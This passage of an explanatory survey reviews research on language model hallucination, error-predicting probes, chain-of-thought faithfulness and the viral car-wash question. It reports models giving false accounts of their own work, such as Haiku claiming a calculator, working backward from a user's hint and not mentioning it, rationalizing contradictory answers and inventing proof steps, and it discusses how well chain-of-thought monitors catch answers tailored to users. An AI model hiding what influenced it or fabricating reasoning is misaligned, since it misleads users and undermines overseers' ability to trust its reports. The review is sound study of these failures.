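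They then looked for features that were active on the last token of a name in one group but not the other. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some without any intervention. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer represent this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger model, and here too the interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity in the layers concerned.

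Part of the mechanism is fairly clear. When a model answers a question about a person, its later layers normally take information from the position of the name. The "unknown" feature promotes a refusal, and it also interferes with recalling facts by reducing how much information those layers take from that position.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before any chat training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction that pretraining already produced.

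### Predicting errors from internal activity

Researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to measure how well such features predict errors. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that scored 0.73 on questions the model had not declined, using readings taken before the model began its answer. The same feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

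Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons that predict hallucination in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining to answer. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words of the answer, and fitted a classifier designed to use as few neurons as possible. The classifier typically needed fewer than one in a thousand neurons.

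On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Without retraining, they were right 63% to 72% of the time on a different set of general questions and 66% to 76% on biomedical ones. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons were right 53% to 68% of the time on these tests. In each of the three model families, the classifier for the larger model was more accurate on trivia.

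The hardest test of transfer used questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. Accuracy was 97% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, worse than the 51% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues interpret these neurons as reflecting a general tendency to comply with requests at the expense of truth. When they amplified the neurons, models usually became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's mistaken objection and obey harmful instructions. On this interpretation, the neurons reflect compliance more than missing knowledge, and making up an answer is one way of complying.

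Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters. The probes worked again, but they transferred unevenly between subjects. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, while one trained on biomedical questions scored 0.97 on that subject but 0.63 on trivia.

The choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons the method selected across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, and none was selected for all three sets.

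Cavus and colleagues also found only small effects when they intervened. Switching off the trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They scored refusals as incorrect, so some of the drop could come from extra refusals. There is good evidence that this kind of activity predicts errors, but much weaker evidence that these particular neurons cause them.

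Most real replies are longer than a trivia answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Another language model with web search labelled the training examples. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases, so the training data contained a fair number of mistakes.

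The simplest version is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activity in one late layer. Obeso and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings differ. The AUROC scores below are for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Linear probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.87 | 0.71 |
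| Long medical replies (not in the training data) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics solutions (not in the training data) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The mathematics result is the most surprising because the probe had learned only from invented entities, and a wrong solution may not contain any. The advantage was less consistent in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. On long replies, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text.

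These scores are too low for many practical uses. The best version, which also retrains part of the model, catches only about 70% of invented entities in long replies when set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make the model stop and abstain when the risk of error looked high, but reducing errors by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

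### Knowledge or familiarity?

A language model has some information about whether it knows something. Its internal activity predicts its errors well above chance, and in Haiku and Gemma 2, changing some of that activity changes whether the model declines to answer. But a model can still answer when it has an internal signal that it doesn't know, because nothing guarantees that the signal will control the output. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know. Strengthening the "unknown" feature had only a modest effect on these replies.

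Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether Haiku's mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on which names are familiar. Familiarity is often a good guide, since a model that has read a lot about someone can usually answer a question about them. But it fails when the model is familiar with the person and not with the particular fact, as seems to have happened with Karpathy.

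One of Obeso and colleagues' results also fits the familiarity reading. Their probes worked almost as well when one model read text that a different model had written, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. They take this to mean that the probes mostly pick up general features of factuality. A probe in one model has no access to another model's internal state, so it can't be detecting the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. A plausible explanation is that models trained on similar text tend to be unfamiliar with the same facts.

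Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the familiarity reading more directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is true. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. If it has learned nothing about the person in the question, it may guess a city.

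They gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. They counted an error as driven by an association if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) met this criterion.

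Probes on Llama's internal activity separated correct answers very well from errors not driven by an association, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors driven by an association, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did no better than chance on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. Mistral showed the same pattern.

Some of this contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, because they defined the groups by the flow of information from the name. A probe that reads this flow would therefore be expected to perform poorly. They acknowledge the overlap, but probes on other parts of the model, such as its activity at the last token, also performed poorly. The experiment was also limited to short factual completions.

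I would not conclude from this that the signal is pure familiarity.

A score of 0.69 is poor but above chance, and Haiku's "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. Both results are weak evidence that some information about the missing fact gets through, although the Haiku comparison used only one question about each man.

Errors driven by an association are also more common on popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. In Llama, these errors made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of all answers about the most popular.

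Errors caused by a misleading association are also hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions like those it had guessed at without an association, while still answering those it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of the kind it had guessed at without an association, but only 28% of those where an association had misled it. It was no more likely to decline the misleading questions than those it had originally answered correctly, of which it declined 29.5%.

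## A calculation the model described but did not carry out

Haiku also gave false accounts of its own arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation inside the model.

### A square root, a cosine and a hint

The cosine turns an angle into a number between −1 and 1. The first step in finding it for a very large angle is to subtract the complete turns. If 23423 is in degrees, subtracting 65 complete turns leaves 23°, which has a cosine of about 0.92. If it is in radians, the usual unit in programming, subtracting 3,727 turns leaves about 5.57 radians, which has a cosine of about 0.76. A model without a calculator would have to write out steps like these or do something equivalent internally. The attribution graph for Haiku's answer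 contains nothing that looks like such a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing.

For comparison, the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to get 0.8. On this problem, the written explanation matched what they could see of the model's internal work.

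In another version of the cosine problem, which involved multiplying the cosine by 5, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and since 0.8 × 5 is 4, its steps seemed to confirm the user's result. The graph shows that Haiku had instead worked backward from the user's answer to find the cosine that would produce it. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 lead to features for dividing by 5, and these lead to 0.8, which Haiku presented as the cosine.

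To test this account, the researchers suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" made Haiku less likely to write the 8.

The researchers also changed the number in the hint, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone labels a feature. On the cosine problem, which Haiku could not solve, its steps changed with the hint and consistently ended at the answer the user had suggested. Haiku could solve the square root problem, and there it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and finished with the right answer whatever the hint was, despite some second-guessing.

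The evidence that Haiku worked backward from the hint is stronger than the evidence that it guessed without one. The researchers found a mechanism for working backward and changed the answer by interfering with it. Their evidence for guessing is only that they found no mechanism, using a method that Anthropic says captures a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. Although Haiku's statement about the calculator is false either way, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done some work they couldn't see. For instance, it could have learned that the cosine of a random large number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0, because the cosine changes slowly there. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, so knowing this would improve a guess.

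The method also cannot explain why Haiku used the hint, because it takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. The problems were artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could detect an invented calculation that nobody suspected.

### The schoolbook method for 36 + 59

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn at school.

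The attribution graph for "95" shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the steps the researchers traced did not include carrying the 1 or adding the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by whatever internal method training produced, so its explanation need not match its method.

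Haiku can use its internal route for addition even when nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, so the last digit of the year comes from adding 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports the weak reading of "pattern completion", on which a model can learn general procedures from text. Haiku had learned a procedure that works, but its description of how it adds did not come from that procedure.

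### Omitted causes, invented steps and idle steps

An explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer. When Haiku writes that 0.8 × 5 = 4, a reader can't tell from the arithmetic that the 0.8 came from the user's hint. An explanation can also include a step that never happened, such as using a calculator. And it can consist entirely of true statements that had no effect on the answer. A model that has often read that 91 is not prime, and would say so immediately, might still write "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime". The line is correct and persuasive, but deleting it would not change the answer.

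Each of these faults needs a different test. Researchers look for an omitted cause by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the model mentions what they changed. They need a log of the model's actions or some view of its internal activity to find an invented step. They look for idle steps by altering the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

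A chain of thought can also depend on its own earlier text in ways that its logic doesn't show. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this with a quantity D, which is how much the earlier steps help to predict the later steps and the answer, beyond what the question already gives away. They split it into two parts:

D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ is the information each new step gets from the steps that logically support it, and D₁ is the extra information it gets from the rest of the preceding text. The ratio D₁/D measures unfaithfulness. For example, if "12 eggs per box" and "3 boxes" support "36 eggs", any effect an unrelated earlier remark has on the "36" counts toward D₁.

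On mathematics and multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues found that answers with a higher share of unexplained dependence consistently came with more uncertainty. That share was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correctness, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps above it are an honest record. Their ratio is not designed to catch idle steps, which add little to either part of D, so a chain padded with true but useless steps could still score well.

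### How often models admit to using a hint

Most experiments on faithfulness look for omitted causes, because a researcher who plants a cause knows what the explanation should include. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggestion attributed to an authority or examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

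Those models had no special training in writing long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models that had such training, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. In Young's account of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the chains of thought disclosed this in less than 2% of cases.

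Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models, most with publicly available weights. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. The five hints that consisted of added text were influential in 10,276 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

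The model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly.

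A second way of scoring the same runs shows how much the result depends on the judge. It first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three models judged only the runs with no match.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
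| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about hints that exert social pressure, but the hint giving a professor's opinion moves from second lowest to highest in openness when the scoring changes. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other grounds for the answer. That is an omission only if an explanation has to admit relying on a cause, rather than just mention it. The count of influenced runs is also somewhat noisy, because an unsure model could have switched to the suggested option for an unrelated reason.

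The gap between the chain of thought and the final answer depends less on these choices. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that models learn to write short final answers that omit most of their working. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

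Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on 445 logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the model's working, so the model has to address the conflict in writing.

### Hints in emails and search results

In ordinary use, the information that sways a model may come from a document or search result instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested this on 15 open models, including the 2026 models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They wrote scenarios about contested issues, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of what the user thought. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of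 a tool call, and it either summarized the user's preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browser history.

Among the answers that agreed with the user's preference, Gema and colleagues then counted those whose chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference was not enough. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, even though its wording was identical. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for AI2's OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

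Telling the models to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, this was mainly because the model more often followed a preference in the user's message without saying so.

Gema and colleagues point out that their measure concerns what a model discloses, not what caused its answer. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers they analysed agreed with the planted preference. Each question had only two predefined sides, so some of these answers probably agreed by coincidence. In those cases the model could not have recorded following the preference, because it did not follow it. They excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any planted evidence, which helps but does not rule out coincidence. If evidence from tools influences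 models less, a larger share of the matching answers would be coincidental, and part of the gap would have nothing to do with disclosure.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Experiments with planted hints show what models can leave out of their reasoning, but ordinary prompts rarely contain such hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used plain factual questions. They asked each question in two directions, for example "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and kept only the 4,834 pairs for which answering "yes" to both or "no" to both would be a contradiction.

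Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the published example, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked the reverse, whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to notice that the model changed its standard.

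To find such cases systematically, they collected ten answers to each question from 15 leading models and one base model. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on had a correct answer that went against this leaning.

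The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of current rates. The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a higher rate (3.25%) than Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a related assistant (2.09%), so training to please users is unlikely to be the whole cause.

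Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalization, in which the form of the question inclines the model towards "yes" or "no" and the model then writes an argument for that answer. They also found that the model's internal activity partly encodes this leaning before the reasoning begins. But a reversed question might instead lead the model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film. In that case the reasoning would be wrong but would still reflect how the model reached its answer.

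In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, inconsistent facts were the only discrepancy, so this objection could apply to a large share of the cases. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the model changed facts selectively, giving a correct value in one direction and a wrong one in the other. In a median of 18% of pairs, the model used the same facts in both directions and changed only the argument, which the objection cannot explain.

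Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. On some questions, it wrote that it lacked the information to answer when given the smaller budget, but with the larger one it kept writing until it had made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

The same study found invented steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which an equation has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination. The final answer, n = 1, was correct, so a grader who looked only at the answer would have given it full marks.

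### When the written steps are needed

With both the planted hints and the reversed questions, a model can answer without writing any steps, by copying a professor's choice or leaning towards "no". If a harder problem can't be solved without the model using its own intermediate results, the steps have to contain at least some of the real work, so reading them is informative even if they leave something out.

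The Putnam results give this reply some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 69 of 215 problems right without extended thinking and 114 with it. The square root example also fits, since Haiku's steps followed the hint only on the problem it couldn't solve. For such reasons, instead of faithfulness, some researchers now ask about monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect behaviour that matters. Young notes that Baker and colleagues think the text could be very informative for this purpose even when it is unfaithful.

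However, an improvement in accuracy does not prove that the content of the steps caused it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better with filler tokens before the answer, which carry no information about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 51.0% to 61.7% on the first task but only from 96.0% to 97.0% on the second. Each extra token gives a model another round of internal computation, and these models evidently used some of it for work that the text does not show. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought could therefore come from its length, and a fluent chain might raise accuracy even if its content does not contribute to the answer.

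How much a chain of thought helps a monitor also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues asked a separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers tailored to the user's preference. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it read both the answer and the chain of thought. Adding the chain of thought to the answer raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 for evidence in the user's message, and did not clearly improve it for evidence from a tool. Agreeing with someone takes no long calculation, so this result does little to weaken the claim about hard problems, but people would want a monitor to catch this kind of influence.

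In its "Safety overview" of September 2026, OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

### Asking a model how it got the answer

Haiku described carrying the 1 when asked directly how it had added 36 and 59. That description would count as introspection only if it depended on what actually happened inside the model. But a model could give it without any access to its own computation, because the same description fits any sum in which the ones add up to more than 9, however the model computed it.

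Models may have some ability to introspect. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that some of its experiments had found introspection, though it was limited and unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues had already suggested that more advanced models might develop better mechanisms for self-knowledge than Haiku's signals for familiar names. Even if a model sometimes reports its internal state correctly, its reports are hard to rely on because the accurate ones read like its imitations of human explanations.

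When Arcuschin and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet their own illogical steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as clearly illogical. This requires only the ability to follow an argument, not access to the process that produced the step. Rereading would not reveal that a hint had influenced Haiku's cosine value, but recalculating it would show that 0.8 is wrong in both degrees and radians.

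## Why models advised walking to a car wash

Haiku could not look up the cosine that the problem required. Models can also give wrong answers, with plausible reasons, to easy questions that contain everything they need. In early 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models said to walk.

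柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday on 13 February that a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away had gone viral. In the original post, ChatGPT recommended walking, on the grounds that the distance was short and the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer who tried the question got the same recommendation from ChatGPT. Gemini's answer was to drive, and it included a question about whether the alternative was to wash the car by telekinesis.

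The wrong answers usually include an argument. GLM-5 wrote that starting the car for such a short trip would wear the engine and might damage the battery, and that walking would take about as long. These reasons are plausible but unrelated to washing a car.

### Which models got it wrong

The largest test came from Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question with no system prompt, made it choose between "walk" and "drive", and asked for its reasoning. Of the 53 models, 42 said to walk, Wunderlich reported on the forum Hacker News (felix089, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*). In ten further runs per model, only five models were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model were wrong every time.

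The news aggregator AI-Radar gives a breakdown of the single run that also totals 11 correct models. They include one of nine from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), one of 12 from OpenAI (GPT-5) and three of eight from Google (all Gemini 3 models).

Several models released in 2026 also failed. GLM-5 was right in that single run but chose walking in Opper's 50-model poll, *I want to wash my car*, where walking received 36 of 49 votes. In another Opper poll, also titled *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini. The July 2026 paper *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* includes wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. One of these answers calls the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommends walking.

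All the failures that can be traced to a specific model version come from models released before the summer of 2026. A newer model's correct answer is weak evidence that it reasons better, because the question and its answer have been widely available online since February.

Some people blamed the question for being unclear. It doesn't say where the car is, and the car could already be at the car wash. But the responses that recommended walking generally cited the distance, not that possibility.

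In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says the failures typically come from smaller models or from models with "thinking" switched off. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, supports the idea that what a model writes before it answers affects its answer. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right with a bare prompt, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before recommending anything. Telling it about the user's car and where the car was parked raised accuracy to only 30%. Stating the task probably helps because "get the car washed" then becomes part of the text from which the model computes its recommendation.

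This remedy can fail when the instructions are part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alone, the instructions produced the right answer in all 100 trials. They were then placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, and produced the right answer in none of 20 trials with the first prompt and six of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving.

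### A frequent shortcut against the path the question requires

The usual explanation is that short distances go with walking in most of a model's training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical theory and uses the car wash question as one illustration. In this theory, the model finds a "key", a feature that suggests what the prompt is about, and the key calls up a task that produces an answer. "50 metres" calls up the task of choosing transport by distance, which gives "walk", while "car wash" calls up the task of getting the car washed, which gives "drive".

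A shortcut here is a common association that yields an answer without using the facts that decide the question. Their Theorem 3.4 gives conditions under which the shortcut wins. With s for the shortcut and c for the correct path, it states:

P(y_s | z) / P(y_c | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k_c, t_c)] · [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y_c | z; k_c, t_c)] ≳ 1

- z is the prompt, y_s is the shortcut answer ("walk") and y_c is the correct one ("drive").
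- k is a key and t is a task.
- π(k, t) is how common that combination of key and task is in the training text.
- P(y | z; k, t) is the probability of the answer if the model follows that path.
- ≳ means "at least, roughly".

The odds of "walk" over "drive" are at least roughly the product of two ratios. The first is how much more common the shortcut is than the correct path in the training text. The second is how strongly the shortcut leads to "walk", compared with how strongly the correct path leads to "drive". By the theorem, this product is at least about 1, so the model favours walking.

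The last part follows almost directly from the paper's definition and assumptions. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more common combination and assume that it leads to its answer at least as strongly as the correct path leads to its own. They also assume that only these two paths matter and that neither produces the other's answer.

The explanation depends mostly on one further assumption, that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two paths, though normally it would. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortcut is nine times as common in training, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 for walking. Suppose also that the words "I want to wash my car" are 20 times as likely in a question where the car has to come along as in one where only the distance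 matters. The odds for walking are then 9/20, or 0.45 to 1. If each path always leads to its own answer, the model outputs "drive" with a probability of about 69%.

Under the theorem's assumption, the same words don't change the odds, which stay at 9 to 1, so the model answers "walk" 90% of the time. The theorem's conclusion that frequency decides the answer therefore depends on excluding the evidence that could have outweighed frequency.

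Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes keys a model has rarely seen together, so it hasn't learned which one matters when both appear. This is plausible for "50 metres" and "car wash" before February 2026, but much less plausible afterwards.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues also relax the assumption by letting the prompt multiply the weight of each path by anything from 1/B to B, where B is a fixed limit. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if its prior odds exceed B². In the example, evidence of 20 to 1 requires B² to be at least 20, so prior odds of 9 are too low to guarantee that the shortcut dominates. This version is more believable, but it amounts to little more than the claim that a strong habit beats weak evidence, which is true of any system that follows Bayes' rule. Applying it to a real model would require measuring the prior odds and B, but Hu and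 colleagues say they observed neither the relevant training frequencies nor the weights that models give to the paths.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It omits a factor that depends on the share of each key's use in training that comes from the two tasks. This factor can be well below 1, so the shortcut can lose even when all the stated assumptions hold.

### Facts a model knows but does not use

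The experiments in the same paper are more informative than the theorem. Hu and colleagues built a test called TRAPQA. The first of its two parts has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both members of the pair, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten.

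In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the model about the deciding fact for each scientist, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" This shows whether missing knowledge could explain a wrong answer. In another condition, the prompt included full profiles of both scientists.

| Model and setting | Wrong, given only the names | Wrong, among questions where it knew both facts | Wrong, given full profiles |
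|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
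| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both factual questions correctly. These shares probably overstate what the models knew, since a model that guessed on two yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time. But guessing probably doesn't explain most of the pattern. With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both factual questions correctly for 76% of the pairs and still chose the wrong scientist in almost a fifth of those.

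The results fit the general idea of a shortcut better than they fit the theorem. Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, so the content of a prompt can clearly change the error rate. The simplest version of the frequency account, that models drift towards whatever is most common in their training text, also fails. If it were true, models would make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but they made fewer. For Claude with low thinking, the error rate was 17% in that case and 34% otherwise.

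Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a scientist and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, instead of fame in general. That could be right, and famous scientists may be easier to remember accurately. But the researchers did not measure how common those links are, so this part of the theory remains untested.

The second part of TRAPQA has 500 everyday questions that resemble the car wash question. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the options are to tow the trailer there or walk without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 18 errors (3.6%), GPT-5.2 made 44 (8.8%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 81 (16.2%) and the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 made 182 (36.4%). On 211 of the questions, at least one model was wrong.

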